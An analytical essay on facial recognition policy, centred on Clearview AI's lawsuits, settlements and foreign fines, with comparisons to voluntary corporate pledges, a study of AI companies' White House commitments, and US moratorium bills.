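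Schumer released a "roadmap" for AI legislation in May 2024. Greer criticized it in Fight for the Future's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman*, whose title refers to OpenAI's chief executive. She found almost nothing meaningful in the roadmap about policing, immigration or workers' rights, which did not surprise her because Clearview, Microsoft and Amazon had got "far more air time" than human rights groups and AI policy experts.

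Greer gave no count of speakers and did not trace any passage to a company, so her explanation for what the roadmap left out is a plausible guess. Senators also have their own reasons to avoid a fight over policing. The roadmap was only a plan, so it is not proof that companies got a lenient law.

### The pledges Fight for the Future collected

Fight for the Future has itself collected many voluntary promises, which are no more enforceable than Amazon's. With Tom Morello of Rage Against the Machine, it persuaded more than 40 large music festivals, including Coachella and SXSW, to confirm that they would not use facial recognition. By June 2020, it had similar assurances from more than 60 colleges and universities after a campaign with Students for Sensible Drug Policy.

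Columbia University shows how such an assurance can fail. It had told Fight for the Future, "We do not have facial recognition technology on this campus", and said it had no plans to get any. Then its name appeared on Clearview's leaked client list. The group thought an employee had probably used the software without the administration's knowledge. If so, Columbia's statement was honest but wrong, since administrators can't rule out free trials they don't know about. The group wanted universities to ban the technology on campus and hold staff accountable. Such a ban would be stricter than a press statement but still an internal policy.

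Greer said in February 2020 that the group ran such campaigns because slowing the technology down "can buy us some time, but it can only do so much". The group could therefore collect promises and still consistently demand a law. But by the same standard her verdict on Amazon looks harsh, because a six-year pause, if Amazon has kept to it, is also a long delay. Greer could reply that a festival doesn't sell facial recognition or lobby Congress about it, so it has less to gain from a promise that heads off a law.

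### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Supporters say the main advantage of voluntary rules is speed. In July 2023 seven AI companies made commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. In a statement on the think tank ITIF's website, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that governments and companies can create and refine such "soft law" much faster than legislation. The events of June 2020 support their argument. Amazon and Microsoft announced their pauses within two days of each other, while Congress was still considering a moratorium six years later.

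In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well 16 companies, including nine that signed later, had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

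The average score was 52 per cent in the final version of the study by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief would need to copy it.

These poor scores measure how much companies disclosed. A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. In other ways the scoring was generous, since companies that don't make images or audio got credit for the commitment to watermark them. The study also had no comparison group of companies under binding rules, and Wang and colleagues say there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

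The commitments covered generative AI, not face databases, so the scores are not direct evidence about Clearview. The more relevant finding is that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. Amazon's pause and Columbia's denial also lacked monitoring, and the doubts about each came from a leak or a lawsuit.

Public protest can sometimes work without a formal promise, as it did with Meta's smart glasses. In early 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was developing facial recognition for the glasses. Fight for the Future signed a letter about them, which the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published in March. In April, Fight for the Future and 74 other groups told Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" the feature (The Washington Times, 2026).

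On 4 June WIRED revealed that much of the system was already in an app on more than 50 million phones, though Meta had not switched it on. The software would turn the faces a wearer saw into faceprints, compare them with a database on the wearer's phone and store the ones it did not recognise. Meta removed nearly all of it the next day. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, presented this as a win for public outcry. Meta did not tell WIRED why it removed the code, and a spokesman called the feature "purely exploratory", according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts thought the episode showed that stronger privacy laws were needed.

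If publicity was the reason, it worked in a day, faster than any regulator could have acted, and before anyone had used the feature. But the campaigners' letters had not been enough, and journalists had to read the app's code to get a result. Meta said it had made no final decision about the feature, so it could restore the code in any update, and someone would have to find it again.

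## What binding law did to Clearview, 2020 to 2026

Clearview's May 2020 promise to drop its private customers became enforceable two years later, when it settled a lawsuit under BIPA. The ACLU had sued in Cook County, Illinois, on 28 May 2020, joined by its Illinois branch and four local groups, including organisations for survivors of sexual violence and for sex workers. They alleged that Clearview had taken the faceprints of millions of people in Illinois without the notice and written consent the law requires, and asked for a court order rather than money. Clearview denied the claims, failed to get the case dismissed in August 2021 and settled in May 2022 without admitting liability.

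### The 2022 settlement

Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview accepted these terms:

- It may not give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, unless BIPA exempts the transaction or Clearview meets the law's consent requirements. This term is permanent.
- For five years it may not give access to any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, or to any private entity there.
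- It must delete the faceprints it held before it stopped serving private customers, once other lawsuits no longer oblige it to preserve them.
- It must let Illinois residents upload a photograph to block search results that show them, and spend $50,000 on advertising this option.
- For five years it must try to filter out photographs whose location data points to Illinois.
- It must pay $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs.

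The term on private customers improved on the promise because the plaintiffs can take Clearview back to court if it breaks the order. But Common Dreams (2022) quoted a New York Times report that Clearview could still serve banks, and could sell companies its algorithm without the database. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, the company also had to stop giving free trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge. Officers in Raleigh had used such trials to get around their department's ban.

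The deletion term did much less. It allows Clearview to compute the same faceprints again under an exemption to BIPA, which exempts government contractors. Clearview had dropped its private customers by then, so it declared that it was operating under an exemption. The plaintiffs acknowledged that it would re-create the faceprints or had already done so. People who had never consented could therefore stay in the database, unless they lived in Illinois and opted out or the location filter caught their photographs.

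The agreement also leaves Clearview free to work for federal agencies, "even those in Illinois", and for state and local agencies everywhere else. An ICE agent in Chicago may therefore run a search that a Chicago police officer may not. Clearview AI correctly announced that the settlement did not change its business with government agencies. By the time of the settlement, a lawsuit by the privacy group EPIC had produced thousands of pages about ICE's use of Clearview and similar services, according to EPIC's *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022). ICE signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025, which the settlement allowed.

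The bar on Illinois police lasts five years from 11 May 2022, when the judge signed the consent order (ACLU, *Signed Consent Order*, 2022), so it expires in May 2027. The plaintiffs have promised not to sue over the same practices as long as Clearview complies, so extending the bar would probably take a new law.

Some of Clearview's opponents saw these limits immediately. Albert Fox Cahn of S.T.O.P. thanked the ACLU but said "we need a national ban". Adam Schwartz of the digital-rights group EFF told Security Management that other states should copy BIPA but must also ban government use of face recognition (*Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*).

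### Is face matching protected speech?

Clearview's main defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers its business. According to Knowing Machines, a research project, the company has argued this in every suit against it. Clearview says it has a right to collect and analyse the photographs because they are public. A First Amendment clinic at Duke University, with the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, supported the company in the Illinois case. They argued that telling a customer who is in a picture is speech, so every step towards producing that answer must be speech too.

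If that is right, a law that restricts faceprinting may have to pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to serve it. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass because it requires only an important interest and a restriction that does not go much further than necessary.

The plaintiffs answered in the *Clearview ACLU Surreply Brief* that they objected to the harvesting of private information without consent, not to the collection or comparison of public images. A holiday photograph on Instagram may be public, but viewers cannot see in it the 512 numbers that Clearview's software computes from the face. On this view, BIPA regulates measuring bodies and burdens speech only incidentally, so intermediate scrutiny is the right test.

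Two courts agreed on which test to apply to BIPA. In the ACLU's case, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson found that the law does not single out any message and that its demands are justified, as the law firm Willkie (2021) reported. Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* reports that a federal judge hearing other BIPA claims decided that building the database involved both speech and nonspeech conduct. Both were early rulings that let the lawsuits continue without deciding whether Clearview had broken the law. The settlement ended the ACLU's case before a higher court could consider the question.

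The distinction between a photograph and a faceprint is a convincing defence of a consent rule. It is a weaker defence of a ban on all face matching by private companies, because that would also prevent matching that everyone involved had agreed to. Fight for the Future's 2020 proposal partly avoided this problem by exempting uses with consent. A ban on government use should be safer still, since a legislature can limit what its own agencies buy without restricting Clearview's speech.

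### A settlement paid in shares

Other people sued Clearview for money, and a judicial panel combined eleven of their cases in a federal court in Illinois. Clearview could not pay. The mediator, a retired judge named Wayne Andersen, attested that it could not meet a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". The two sides therefore agreed that everyone in the United States whose face was or had been in the database would share a payment equal to a 23 per cent stake in the company. Using a valuation from January 2024, the stake was worth

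23 per cent × $225 million = $51.75 million

The money would arrive only if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, by September 2027, demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the approval on 13 July 2026. Its decision, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (FindLaw, 2026), was based on how the lawyers had divided the stake. Each person in Illinois would get ten shares, each person in California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had negotiated solely for that last group. All eight original class representatives had also refused to endorse the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them.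 The case is now back with the district judge, and the parties may try again.

Two objectors had complained, more basically, that the victims would be paid more if Clearview scanned more faces and prospered. Public Citizen, the consumer group that brought the appeal, argued that the settlement required people to endorse the activity they were suing over. The court called such criticisms thoughtful but did not reject the deal because of them. Clearview had little cash, so it could either offer shares or go bankrupt, and a trial might have left the class with nothing.

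The judges added that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. They left the decision about what to do with such technology to "the political branches". Six years of American lawsuits had thus ended with judges referring Clearview's opponents to Congress and the states, which helps Greer's case for legislation but does not show that legislators should choose a ban.

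### Fines abroad and the British case

European regulators concluded that Clearview's practices violated European law, but they had trouble enforcing it. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the earlier decision. Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines. The four main ones total €90.5 million, far more than Andersen thought the company could afford, so collecting them might have closed it. But Clearview has no office in the European Union for the regulators to pursue.

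Canada's investigation had a more visible effect, at least on sales. Clearview operated there from 2019 until it left in July 2020, and the Federal Court of Appeal has since revived a proposed class action, as Biometric Update reported in *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*.

In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a lower tribunal ruled that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling, upholding three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* described the fine as restored, but the Upper Tribunal sent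 the case back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether the penalty was justified.

Much of the dispute is about the word "monitoring". The UK GDPR, Britain's data protection law, applies to a company with no British office if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, a law firm's commentary, the tribunal looked at what the pictures show, such as people drinking, smoking, holding money or attending a sporting event. It held that gathering and sorting such pictures so that someone can later analyse the person is monitoring.

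Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview denied that its technology monitors behaviour, as Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The denial is not absurd, because Clearview does not pick out individuals to follow, and probably nobody will ever search for most of the people in its database. But an officer who runs a search can see what someone was doing on many occasions over several years, only because Clearview had already collected and kept the pictures.

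Clearview also argued that its work falls outside the law because its customers are foreign governments. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Privacy International, a charity that intervened on the regulator's side, replied that only states can claim that kind of protection, not their private contractors. In Illinois, working only for governments had taken Clearview outside BIPA. The Upper Tribunal has rejected the equivalent argument in Britain, so this appeal could matter far more to Clearview than the fine itself.

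According to Burt, Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business. This may be an exaggeration, since the company already filters out some Illinois photographs and accepts requests to opt out. But a photograph seldom shows where the person in it lives, so removing everyone in Britain would be much harder than skipping files with a location tag. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, and if they rule for the regulator, it would still have the problem of enforcing the ruling against an American company.

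### Clearview in 2026

None of this stopped the database from growing. Clearview had three billion images in January 2020 and more than 60 billion by the time of the class settlement, according to the National Law Review's *First BIPA Litigation Class Members Receive Equity Clearview AI*. The ACLU had reported in 2022 that Clearview expected even faster growth, to 100 billion images within a year, enough to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable. At the invented error rate used earlier, one search of 60 billion images would produce 60,000 false matches, compared with 3,000 for three billion.

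The product may also be about to change. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, September 2026) reports on a tool that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates. Officers now have to open the source links and piece this together themselves. Automation would make a search quicker and cheaper, but it would also make a false match more damaging, because the officer might receive a detailed profile of the wrong person. Clearview would also find it harder to deny that it monitors people, although the British case concerns a decision from 2022 and the prototype doesn't show what the company was doing then.

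Clearview's survival is a problem for Greer's argument that law succeeds where promises fail. Courts and regulators in several countries have acted against the company for six years, yet its database is now twenty times as large and it has a contract with ICE, so perhaps a ban would have failed too.

Greer's side can reply that none of these measures banned the product. BIPA required consent and exempted government contractors, while the European authorities imposed fines they could not collect. The one outright prohibition an American court imposed, on selling access to most private customers, seems to have worked. The Seventh Circuit noted that Clearview has served only government agencies and their contractors since the ACLU settlement, if not earlier. This is decent evidence that Clearview obeys a clear order from a court that can punish it. But the order arose under a consent law, so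 it is also evidence that regulation with a right to sue can achieve a lot without a statutory ban.

The reply is weaker abroad. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, which is close to a ban on Clearview's method. The Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, so a firm that sells only to American agencies can probably keep scraping European faces. An American ban would avoid this weakness because Clearview is based in New York and its main customers are American.

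### What the campaign for a ban has won

Congress has not passed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which members introduced in June 2020. Five of them, including Representative Rashida Tlaib and Senator Ed Markey, reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, explains that the bill would prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and withhold federal grants from states and local governments that do not adopt a matching ban. It would close the gap that the 2022 settlement left for ICE and put pressure on the police departments that make up much of the rest of Clearview's market.

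The sponsors rely heavily on evidence of errors, citing two wrongful-arrest suits the ACLU filed in Maryland and Florida in 2026 and a NIST study from December 2019. In that study, one-to-one matching produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The arrests are strong evidence that police still misuse the results, but the study is seven years old and Clearview's later scores are much better. Greer's second objection, that accurate software makes mass tracking possible, would be a stronger basis for the bill.

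Fight for the Future has also supported a narrower measure, Markey's ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which it endorsed in February 2026. In *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), Lia Holland, the group's campaigns and communications director, called banning ICE from using the technology "a great start". Holland said the group also wanted to ban it for city and state governments and for businesses in places open to the public, because data moves between them. Holland argued that the technology creates a record of people's identities, movements and affiliations whether ICE runs the software itself or receives results from cameras at a hardware store.

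This is a good argument against relying on the Illinois settlement, which treats private and government customers as separate problems. It also shows that the group will accept a partial ban on the way to a full one. That is consistent with Greer's rejection of the companies' partial measures in 2020 and 2021, because a law that stops one agency is harder to undo than a company's pause.

Campaigners have had more success locally, though local laws usually restrict only one kind of user. San Francisco banned government use in 2019, and Boston and Minneapolis later adopted their own bans. In Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, the county executive signed a law on 26 May 2026 that instead forbids businesses to collect, use, keep or sell biometric data, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day. Maung (2026), in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*, notes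 that the law exempts government agencies, even though residents told him they feared what immigration officers might do with such data. A bill is pending in New York City, and the state senate passed a biometric privacy bill on 3 June.

Portland, Oregon, has come closest to what Fight for the Future asked for after the Clearview leak. In 2020 it banned government and private use of facial recognition in public places. But a city cannot tell federal agencies what software to use, so the ban does not stop an ICE agent there from searching Clearview.
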